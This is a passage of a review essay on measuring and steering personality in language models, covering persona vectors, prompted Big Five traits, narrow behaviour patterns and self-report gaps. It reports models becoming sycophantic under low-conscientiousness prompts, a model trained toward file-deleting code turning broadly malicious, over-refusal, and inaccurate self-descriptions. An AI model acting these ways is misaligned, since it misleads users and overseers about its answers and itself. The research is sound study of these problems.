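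Zhang and colleagues then used the same features on a test of social abilities and found both gains and losses. More agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence but weakened performance on several tasks that require initiative. More extraversion improved expression and the ability to take another person's perspective but hurt attention to detail. More neuroticism hurt rule-following but improved creativity. They note that these patterns resemble findings in people. Some resemblances would turn up by chance, given how many abilities were tested and how large the human literature is, but the results show that adjusting one trait can affect skills well outside a personality test.

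### Unwanted changes in other traits

Prompts have similar side effects. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used lists of adjectives to set Big Five traits in five models. The prompt for low conscientiousness begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible". Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire under every prompt, and the scores show how far the other four traits moved. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, converted to points on the five-point scale.

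| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | **−2.8** | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Low conscientiousness | −0.6 | **−2.9** | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.4 |
| Low extraversion | −2.2 | −1.4 | **−2.4** | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Low agreeableness | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | **−3.1** | 0.0 |
| High neuroticism | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 | **+2.4** |

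The target trait changed most in every row, but the low-extraversion prompt reduced openness almost as much as extraversion. The prompt's wording explains part of this, because its adjectives for low extraversion include "unfriendly", "unadventurous" and "gloomy", which also describe low agreeableness, low openness and high neuroticism. Turning agreeableness down also raised GPT-4.1's score on a psychopathy questionnaire from 1.3 to 4.6 out of 5.

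Like the linked traits in *SAC*, these are changes in self-ratings. The researchers also ran the same prompts on tests of knowledge and safety.

### Effects on accuracy and safety

Fitz and colleagues found the largest effects for conscientiousness. The next table compares high and low conscientiousness, averaged over several wordings of the prompt. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

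| Test | What the percentage measures | High | Low | Size of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct answers on general knowledge | 86% | 82% | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that avoid common false beliefs | 80% | 67% | 2.10 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | Correct everyday moral judgements | 69% | 55% | 2.29 |
| ETHICS, deontology | Correct judgements about duties | 67% | 62% | 0.44 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | 74% | 68% | 1.33 |
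| Sycophancy | Concessions when a user rejects the answer | 29% | 76% | 2.14 |

Psychologists conventionally call a *d* above 0.8 large in their field, where scores vary between people. Here, scores vary between models, prompt wordings and repeated runs, so the convention doesn't apply. A fall of only four points on MMLU gives a *d* of 0.95. The paper also gives a *d* of 1.78 for MMLU, calculated from different averages, and does not explain the difference. Lower WMDP scores mean the model supplied less hazardous knowledge, so they are not a loss of safety.

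The change in sycophancy is the most worrying, because a developer who wanted a more relaxed assistant could get one that usually gives in when challenged. The prompts were extreme, though, and a model told to be careless and negligent may be following instructions when it answers badly. The experiment can't show whether the trait itself affects accuracy or the model is acting the part of a poor test-taker.

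Other traits had side effects too. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and by more in two Llama models, but had little effect on general knowledge. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's commonsense ethics score by 10.5 points but affected GPT-4.1 much less.

The effects of combined traits were also not the sum of their separate effects. Low conscientiousness alone substantially lowered MMLU scores, but a persona that combined it with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered them by less than three points. The same persona lowered GPT-4.1's commonsense ethics score by 26.4 points. A developer could not have predicted these results by testing each trait separately. A safety test under the default persona would also miss the ethics drop, and a general knowledge test would show little sign of it.

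### Turning up two traits at once

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen were general traits, including the Big Five, humour, sarcasm and sycophancy. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b rate how strongly each reply expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. That model therefore rated its own replies as well as Qwen's, which could bias the ratings. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 before steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10.

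In Qwen, 16 of the 19 general traits were steerable and three were natural, so at least two of the Big Five must have been steerable. In gpt-oss, seven were steerable, seven were natural and four barely responded. The researchers could not build a vector for evil by the standard method because the model refused to write the examples. Exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination were among the easiest traits to increase, while helpful traits hardly moved, partly because a trait that starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. The audit only turned traits up, so it doesn't show whether steering could remove the helpful ones.

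Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen with every pair of general traits at full strength.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Both remained strong | One dominated | Both fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

When two steerable traits were steered together, both stayed strong in only 29% of pairs, which is a problem for anyone who wants a combination such as bold but cold. Some failures are unsurprising because the list of traits includes near-opposites such as humorous and sombre. Adding two vectors also disturbs the activations more than adding one, 1.4 times as much if the vectors are equally long and at right angles. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same size, so some of the 40 double failures may come from general damage to the model rather than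 conflict between the traits.

### Twenty narrow patterns of behaviour

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used much narrower traits and measured choices instead of self-ratings. Its 20 traits come from five existing questionnaires. Three are facets of conscientiousness from the BFI-2 (organisation, productiveness and responsibility), and four are facets of Honesty-Humility from HEXACO. The others are five kinds of risk-taking, five kinds of impulsiveness, and three ways of giving in to other people.

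For each pattern, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write scenarios with two options, both meant to sound sensible, so that the model couldn't simply pick the more respectable one. The 3,200 scenarios cover four kinds of task, with 40 for each pattern and task:

| Kind of task | Example for organisation |
|---|---|
| First-person choice | What the model would do with thirty jumbled spice jars |
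| Everyday advice | Whether a user should shop with a list |
| Advice on a task | How a cook should manage more than 200 saved recipes |
| Carrying out a task | Turning raw notes from a meeting into a document |

Nine models also answered the original questionnaires. On average, a model's questionnaire score for a pattern differed by 22.7 percentage points from the share of its scenario choices at the high end of that pattern. The gap was at least 40 points in a fifth of cases. It was widest for acting rashly when upset, at 47.5 points, because models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios.

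The gap measures more than inconsistency. A model that scores halfway up a questionnaire scale won't necessarily choose the high option half the time. On the scale for acting rashly when upset, 11 of the 12 items describe impulsive behaviour, so a model that tends to agree with everything will look impulsive. Still, gaps this large are another reason not to check a trait by self-ratings alone.

Behaviour also depended on the task. Profiles from two halves of the scenarios for the same kind of task had an average correlation of 0.93. The profiles for the two kinds of advice correlated at 0.89, but those for first-person choices and for carrying out tasks correlated at only 0.63. For a typical pattern, the share of high-end choices varied by 23.4 points across the four tasks. With 40 scenarios per task, chance would produce a spread of roughly 10 to 16 points, so the real shift is smaller.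 Even so, a model that seems organised when asked what it would do may be less organised when it writes a document.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

Liu and colleagues built a steering direction, which they call a Behavioral Mode Axis, for each pattern. They made two versions from the same scenarios, one using texts that give the reason for each choice and the other using texts that describe only the action.

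Directions from the reasons worked well in all seven models. Without steering, the models picked the less controlled or riskier option 21% of the time. Steering one way raised this to 83% and steering the other way lowered it to 10%, and almost all the answers remained readable. The directions came from first-person scenarios but also worked on the other tasks. The difference between the two extremes was 80 points for first-person choices and 67 points for carrying out tasks.

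The two versions could lead to the same choice with different explanations. In one scenario, six bags of groceries lie mixed up on the kitchen counter and floor. Llama 3.1 8B normally chose to organise them, but both versions of the low-organisation direction made it leave everything in the bags. With the version built from reasons, the model explained that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, as the researchers intended. With the version built from actions, its explanation was apathetic instead. It wrote that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack and that digging through the bags later was no big deal.

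Liu and colleagues call this trait drift. In another scenario, both versions made the model stop work with a storage project unfinished. One explanation was the intended one, that the remaining work was tedious, while the other was that family and friends could deal with the imperfections. The two would look identical in a count of choices, but an assistant that leaves problems for other people may cause trouble in situations where one that dislikes tedious work would not.

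The version built from reasons has an advantage partly because its source texts state the intended motive, which a steered model is likely to repeat. A written explanation also doesn't prove what caused the choice. But the two versions differ internally, not only in wording. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A sparse autoencoder linked the organisation direction built from reasons to improvisation, and the one built from actions to indifference.

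### Are narrow traits cleaner controls?

The directions offer some support for narrow traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for organisation and productiveness, both facets of conscientiousness, had a cosine of only 0.03. A broad direction that averaged the two would have a cosine of about 0.7 with each, so a developer who used it to make the model tidier would also make it work harder. Across all 190 pairs of patterns, the median absolute cosine was 0.13.

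Some narrow traits were much closer. The five kinds of risk-taking had cosines between 0.44 and 0.87. If two directions have a cosine of *c*, pushing one unit along the first also moves the activations *c* units along the second. A developer can cancel the unwanted movement, but the combined push must then be longer by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *c*²)

This factor is about 1.01 for a cosine of 0.13 and 2.0 for a cosine of 0.87. Doubling the steering strength is a serious drawback, because text eventually becomes incoherent as steering gets stronger.

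Even when two patterns have separate directions, steering with one can also change behaviour on the other. Liu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the direction for one pattern and measured the model's choices on another. The figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between steering fully one way and fully the other.

| Direction added | Average cosine with the pattern's own direction, ignoring signs | Change in choices |
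|---|---|---|
| The pattern's own | 1 | 77.9 |
| The most similar other pattern | 0.48 | 63.0 |
| A pattern of middling similarity | 0.14 | 28.0 |
| The least similar pattern | 0.01 | 42.8 |
| A random direction | Close to 0 | 9.1 |

The random directions were as long as the others, so the size of the push explains little of the spillover. A better explanation is that different motives can lead to the same action. When steered towards low organisation, the model asked about scattered recipes left them where they were because collecting them would impose too much structure. When steered towards sensation-seeking, it also left them, because hunting for them would be a thrill. These two directions barely overlapped, so cancelling the overlap between directions can't prevent this kind of spillover.

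The experiment covers only a selection of pairs in one small model and includes no broad traits for comparison. Fitz and colleagues' Big Five results came from prompts and questionnaires, so we can't tell from the two studies whether broad or narrow traits have more side effects. A direct test would build one direction for conscientiousness and one for each of its facets, push each until its target changed by the same amount, and count the changes in everything else.

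Narrow controls can target tidiness without targeting hard work, but each still needs testing on behaviour it wasn't meant to change. The groupings in the source questionnaires are a poor guide to which other behaviours might change. The directions for sincerity and for seeking approval had a cosine of 0.54, higher than that between any two facets of Honesty-Humility. This is one reason Liu and colleagues prefer patterns of behaviour to human trait categories.

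## Should AI behaviour be described with human traits at all?

Human trait words can describe how an AI system behaves, but there is little reason to expect the Big Five or the 16PF to cover everything important about it. Calling a chatbot "patient" is informative if people have seen it stay patient in many conversations. This doesn't show that the five factors group the chatbot's habits correctly, or that its answers to a personality questionnaire are accurate. An objection to the trait words, the factors or the questionnaires may not apply to the others.

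### The case for human trait words

Models learn from human text, and imitating a person is an effective way to predict what that person will write next. A model therefore learns which behaviours go together in people. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes one consequence. After researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner.

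A model trained to delete files also proposed inviting Hitler to dinner. These behaviours have little in common, except that a malicious person might do both. Beckmann and Butlin's explanation is that the training pushed the model along an existing internal direction for evil characters, because this was easier than learning the narrow habit by itself. "Evil" summarises the change better than "deletes files" because it also covers behaviour that the model wasn't trained to produce.

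Developers also use character words when they decide what a model should be like. Anthropic, for example, guides Claude's training with a document that describes a character and values. If a developer tries to make a model warm and honest, it makes sense to check whether the model is warm and honest.

Users tend to see chatbots in these terms too. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues reject the idea that personality tests measure human-like traits in models, but they accept that people often treat models as social partners. They suggest the tests might still provide a standard vocabulary for such interactions. Most people also understand trait words like "patient", while a phrase like "low prompt sensitivity" needs explaining.

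Finally, a century of research on human personality supplies thousands of test items and many predictions to check. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of three language models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation, as research on people would suggest. However, this result partly follows from the definition of agreeableness, which includes being cooperative.

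A scheme built without psychological theory can also be less informative than an established one. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) used software to group trait adjectives from the discussion site Reddit by meaning. One vague group, with words such as "effective" and "patient", made up 62% to 75% of adjective use in the largest communities. A Big Five model distinguished the communities more clearly, with the most conscientiousness language in a forum about ADHD and the most neuroticism language in one about marriage. Because the study concerns human writing, it only suggests that new categories for AI behaviour may be less informative than old ones.

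### Differences between people and differences between models

The Big Five summarises how people differ from one another, and other kinds of variation may not follow the same pattern. For example, people who type fast often make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but anyone who speeds up will probably make more. A pattern found between people may therefore not hold even for a single person over time. Psychologists have raised this objection to personality traits as well. *A Longitudinal Multilevel Study of the "Social" Genotype and Diversity of the Phenotype* cites Molenaar and Campbell's argument that changes within individuals don't follow the structure found between them.

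Models differ from one another for different reasons than people do, mainly because of their training data and the feedback developers give them. Suppose the people who grade one company's models reward replies that are both polite and long, while another company's graders reward neither. Politeness and length would then be correlated across models, and a factor analysis could find a trait combining the two that has no human counterpart. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr et al., 2025) argues that human tests are calibrated to a particular population of people, so treating models' scores on them as evidence of human-like traits is an "ontological error".

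Defenders can reply that models have learned the human pattern. Geng and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of traits followed human ratings fairly closely, which supports this reply for the characters a model can play. The evidence does not support it for differences between models, because four of the Big Five merged when Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models. The objection therefore counts against using the five factors to compare models. People can still rate a model as warm or organised, as long as they don't assume that a warm model will also be modest and trusting.

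### When training makes models alike

Companies train their models towards similar qualities, which helps explain why most models' self-ratings produce the same flattering Big Five profile. A scale can't distinguish between models that score about the same.

Whether a quality that all chatbots share, such as politeness, counts as a trait depends on the definition. *You never narc alone!*, an article on narcissism, quotes a standard definition of a trait as "any distinguishable, relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another". It also describes a trait as a feature of the individual, and in that sense shared politeness is a trait. A developer who wants to know whether the next version will be as polite as the last can compare it with the earlier version or with a written specification.

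The objection is stronger when buyers use human traits to choose between products. Companies make different decisions about things like reply length and how readily a model refuses requests, and these differences may be more useful to a buyer than small differences in agreeableness.

### Questions that presuppose a body

Many items on personality questionnaires make no sense for a language model. In early tests of GPT-3.5, Speed (*Assessing the nature of large language models*, 2023) dropped a sensation-seeking questionnaire because it was mostly about bodily risks, and an empathy questionnaire because it asked about dealings with groups and direct contact with other people.

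For the remaining tests, Speed had to ask the model to pretend it was not an AI. A couple of GPT-3.5's replies stated that it had created a persona based on positive human traits, so its answers may have described an imaginary person. Speed also had it answer as a persona with negative traits. In late July 2023 the model began refusing to pretend, and Speed abandoned a long clinical questionnaire at question 190.

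Researchers can rewrite unsuitable items, and Zierahn and colleagues found that adapted versions could suit models. But rewriting weakens the link with human research, which was one of the main reasons for using these tests. For example, "I leave my belongings around" could become "I leave loose ends in long documents". The new item makes sense for a model, but nobody knows how a large sample of people would answer it or whether it measures the same trait.

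### Behaviours with no scale of their own

Neither framework has a scale for several of the behaviours that developers and users worry about most. The table gives the closest human traits.

| Behaviour | Closest human traits | Why they are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | High agreeableness, low Dominance | A kind and modest adviser can still correct a mistake |
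| Over-refusal (declining harmless requests) | High Rule-Consciousness | Following rules strictly is different from misjudging which requests are harmful |
| Verbosity (adding text nobody asked for) | High extraversion | Talkative people enjoy company, while a long reply may only be padding |
| Hallucination (presenting invented facts as true) | Low conscientiousness | A neat, thorough answer can still cite a source that doesn't exist |

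These behaviours could be just combinations of familiar traits, but then changing a trait should change the behaviour predictably, and the evidence that it does is poor. Han and colleagues found that agreeable personas had little consistent effect on sycophancy. Fitz and colleagues greatly increased it by prompting models to be less conscientious, so a developer who relied on the table's second column would have adjusted the wrong trait.

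A better reply is to add the missing scales. Psychologists did this when they added Honesty-Humility to the five factors, without having to give up words such as "kind". But adding scales for sycophancy and over-refusal means accepting that the original five or sixteen traits are incomplete for AI systems. Some of the new scales would also have to work differently. Measuring over-refusal requires first deciding which requests are harmless, so it needs a set of test requests rather than a list of adjectives.

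### What has the trait?

A trait has to belong to something, and in an AI system there are several candidates. Philosophers have distinguished them to ask which, if any, might have a mind, but the choice also matters for simpler claims such as "this model is agreeable".

| The trait belongs to | What the claim covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (the numbers fixed by training) | Everything the model could write for any prompt | The model can play a saint or a villain |
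| One conversation | The model's replies in that exchange | A new prompt can change the behaviour halfway through |
| A persona | A recognisable character, in any conversation where it appears | Different models may play it differently |
| A deployed product | The model together with its system prompt, filters and tools | The company can change any of these parts |

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense only predicts the next token. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. We can still say its weights have tendencies, just as we call dry sugar soluble, but we have to say under which prompts those tendencies appear.

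In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to something tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls this a thread, and it can continue even if the company switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch introduces a new individual, because the new model has to process the conversation from the start and form its own internal states.

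When researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line. If a different model took over after the first two words of that line, it might end the line with "habit" instead. Personality could also change when one model replaces another. A product that sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another may be more agreeable in some replies than in others, and a single score for the product would hide the difference.

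The language of personality fits personas best. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that, on one plausible theory of what minds are, these characters have minds, and that a character can persist even if several models play it in turn.

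Some evidence for attributing traits to the persona comes from models' internal activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found a direction in a model's activations representing how much it likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil persona, the direction was strongly active for phishing. The direction tracked the current character's preferences rather than a fixed set in the weights.

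Personas may also differ along dimensions other than the Big Five. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters and looked for the main differences between the characters in the models' activations. The largest difference separated characters similar to the default assistant, such as teachers and librarians, from ghosts, demons and nomads. The other dimensions were harder to interpret and varied between models. The choice of characters probably affected this result, since a list with fewer supernatural characters and more office workers might have produced a different main dimension.

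An AI whose behaviour changes with the situation could still have traits, because people's behaviour changes too. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites evidence that 18% to 33% of the variation in people's momentary Big Five states is between people, and the rest is within the same person. A trait describes the average of these states, which becomes stable over enough occasions. If 25% of the variation is between people, an average over 20 independent moments has a reliability of 0.87 (20 × 0.25 / (1 + 19 × 0.25)).

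A person's behaviour can be averaged over the situations of their everyday life, but a model has no equivalent set of situations. The same model may run both a children's tutor and a debt-collection service. Anyone who attributes a trait to an AI system should therefore state the model version, the system prompt and the kinds of task, because an average over one set of conversations may not apply to another.

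### What "anxious" means when it describes a model

Suppose a model answers 5, "very accurate", to the item "I worry about things". We could take this as a summary of behaviour, meaning that the model often writes about what might go wrong and asks for reassurance. We could also take it as a report of an inner state, which could mean either a mechanism that produces the behaviour or a feeling of worry.

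| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model behaves anxiously | People find its replies worried or overcautious in many different situations |
| A mechanism inside the model produces the anxious behaviour | Changing particular activations changes the behaviour |
| The model feels anxious | There is no agreed test |

The answer of 5 doesn't establish any of these claims. The prompt may have described a nervous character, or the model may tend to give high numbers whatever the item says. Even if the model's replies are full of worry, a feeling is only one possible explanation. Its developers may have rewarded warnings about risk. It was also trained on a great deal of writing by worried people, and could reproduce their style without having anything like their feelings.

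With people, we can usually infer worry from worried behaviour because the two normally occur together. We don't know whether they do in models. An answer of 1 doesn't show that a model has no feelings either, since training may have taught it to deny them.

Psychologists often treat a trait as a latent variable, a hidden cause inferred from the behaviour it produces. Peereboom and colleagues explain that most of the traits researchers test in language models are latent variables. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can provide evidence of such a cause. If the model's writing becomes more anxious, that direction affects its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

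Philosophers disagree about how much of a mental state is a matter of behaviour. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel says that to be an extravert is simply to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever the underlying mechanism, and he treats belief the same way. He thinks something that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline case at best. He suggests writing "belief*" for the part that doesn't require consciousness, and expects that people will often forget the asterisk. We could likewise call a model "anxious*" if it only behaves anxiously. Chalmers similarly speaks of a model's "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

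*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow accounts of belief and desire, which leave out conscious experience, from wide accounts, which include it. The paper concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow AI agents built on language models to have beliefs and desires. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to anxiety. Someone can plausibly believe that Paris is in France without feeling anything in particular, but "anxious" normally refers to a feeling.

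The behavioural reading may also seem too easy to satisfy. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the user, because it kept asking questions. One answer is to require the behaviour to persist across many situations, as Schwitzgebel does. ELIZA could ask questions, but it could not use what it learned or notice an evasive answer, so it had very little of the pattern we call curiosity. This requirement is enough for predicting behaviour, but it does not settle whether any system has real desires, which is what the objection is mainly about.

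Readers may well take trait words as describing a mind. *The Language Trap* cites a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The risk is greater with "anxious" and "neurotic", which suggest feelings, than with "organised", which describes something visible in a model's work. "Often warns about unlikely risks" conveys the useful part of "anxious" without suggesting feelings.

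### Measuring behaviour by its effects

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, from March 2026, Zierahn and colleagues propose replacing human trait labels with functional evaluation. Researchers would measure how a model's style of response affects the people working with it, rather than whether the model is agreeable. They could also measure how much its behaviour changes with the context or the wording of a prompt. Zierahn and colleagues also call for a search for stable characteristics specific to language models, such as how strictly they follow instructions. These would have to pass the usual tests for a trait, including repeatability and consistency across situations.

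A company that wants an assistant for its accountants would get little help from an agreeableness score of 4.2 out of 5. It could instead have accountants dispute 100 correct figures, then count how often the assistant gives in and how many errors reach the final accounts. These counts measure the risk directly, and nobody has to decide what agreeableness means for a machine.

Functional evaluation tests a model on a particular task, so results from accounting tests apply only to accounting. A novelist who wants honest criticism would need another test. A trait word is useful if it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. It is uncertain how well trait words do this for models, since Liu and colleagues found that models' tendencies carried over only partly from one kind of task to another. Functional evaluation is safer when the intended use is known, but it is less practical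 for a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can test every use.

### Finding factors in descriptions of models

Another option is to repeat the early trait researchers' work with models instead of people. In *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach*, Müller and Sütterlin (2025) held 400 interview-like conversations with various models, had the models' behaviour rated on adjectives commonly used for human personality, and factor-analysed the ratings. They found five factors, which they named Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness.

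The researchers concluded that people and models have different personality traits, but the factor names suggest a smaller difference. Antagonism is a common name for low agreeableness, Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, and introversion is the low end of extraversion. However, the names are only the analysts' interpretation, and a factor with a familiar name can have different content.

The method has the considerable advantage of avoiding self-report, but its adjectives came from human personality, so the analysis could not produce a factor for over-refusal unless some of the words happened to describe it. The 400 cases were also conversations rather than separate models, so the factors may partly describe how one model's behaviour varies between conversations.

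### Five factors from AI-specific questions

Juan Manuel Contreras used new questions about AI behaviour but ordinary self-report in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Contreras drew up 12 candidate topics from research on AI safety and evaluation, including sycophancy, refusals, hedging and verbosity. He then wrote 300 items, made up of 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each.

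The statements described habits without using words for feelings, as in "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half were reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, responded to every statement 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, measured by 100 of the statements:

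| Factor | A high scorer |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages with the request |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds its own judgement |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help |

The scales were very reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, and the same factors appeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the data separately. This is good evidence that the 25 models describe themselves consistently, but weaker evidence that other models would produce the same factors, because both halves came from the same models. The Verbosity factor, for example, changed considerably when he left out OpenAI's four models.

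The number five is also less certain than it looks. Parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers, suggested 19 factors. Contreras judged most of these to be small by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five because they replicated best and were easiest to interpret. A confirmatory analysis fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.65 (0.95 is conventionally good) even when items could load on several factors. As with Cattell's 35 scales, the choice of items limited which factors could appear.

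Contreras also gave the models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and concluded that his factors were distinct from the Big Five. The strongest correlation between the two sets was 0.53, between Boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after he corrected for 25 comparisons. However, with only 25 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant after that correction. The results show that the two sets of traits are not the same, but they could still overlap a fair amount.

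### Why new traits do not repair self-report

Earlier studies found that models' Big Five scores barely predict their behaviour. This could be because human traits are the wrong ones to ask about, or because models describe themselves inaccurately whatever the question. Contreras used different traits but still relied on self-report, which helps to separate these explanations.

To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 realistic user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. He had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies on the five traits. Three language models also rated every reply except those from their own company's models. The table shows how closely the 25 models' average scores agreed.

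| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the first column are much too low for human trait words to be the whole problem. They average 0.09, which means that self-report accounts for less than 1% of the variation between models in people's ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate average correlation is unlikely.

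The second column shows that people and AI judges agreed moderately well about which models were guarded, bold or verbose. These differences are therefore visible in the replies, which makes it less likely that the new traits themselves explain the poor match with self-report. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78 with self-report, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as close to average, but people rated it much more guarded than most.

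Verbosity may be an exception, perhaps because unrequested text is easy to notice. But its correlation of 0.40 is not statistically significant with 25 models, and self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words in a model's replies (0.12).

Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match the description. A model's self-report can also change with the format of the test. Statements and scenarios on the same topics produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. Much more specific questions may help. Kocielnik and colleagues predicted behaviour better by asking about a single act, though mostly when the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

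The study's twenty requests cover only a small part of what models do, and most of the human-rated replies had only a few raters. The study also doesn't show that AI-specific traits are useless. Contreras derived his factors from what models said about themselves, so the factors may not be the main ways in which models' behaviour differs, but people could still recognise most of them in the replies. A trait such as "guarded" may describe a model better when people judge it from the model's answers than when the model describes itself.

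Using another language model as the judge is not a complete solution. On Responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap, which was only just statistically significant and needs repeating. Still, a developer who checked a model's self-description only against another model's ratings might conclude that the questionnaire worked, when human readers of the same replies would mostly disagree.
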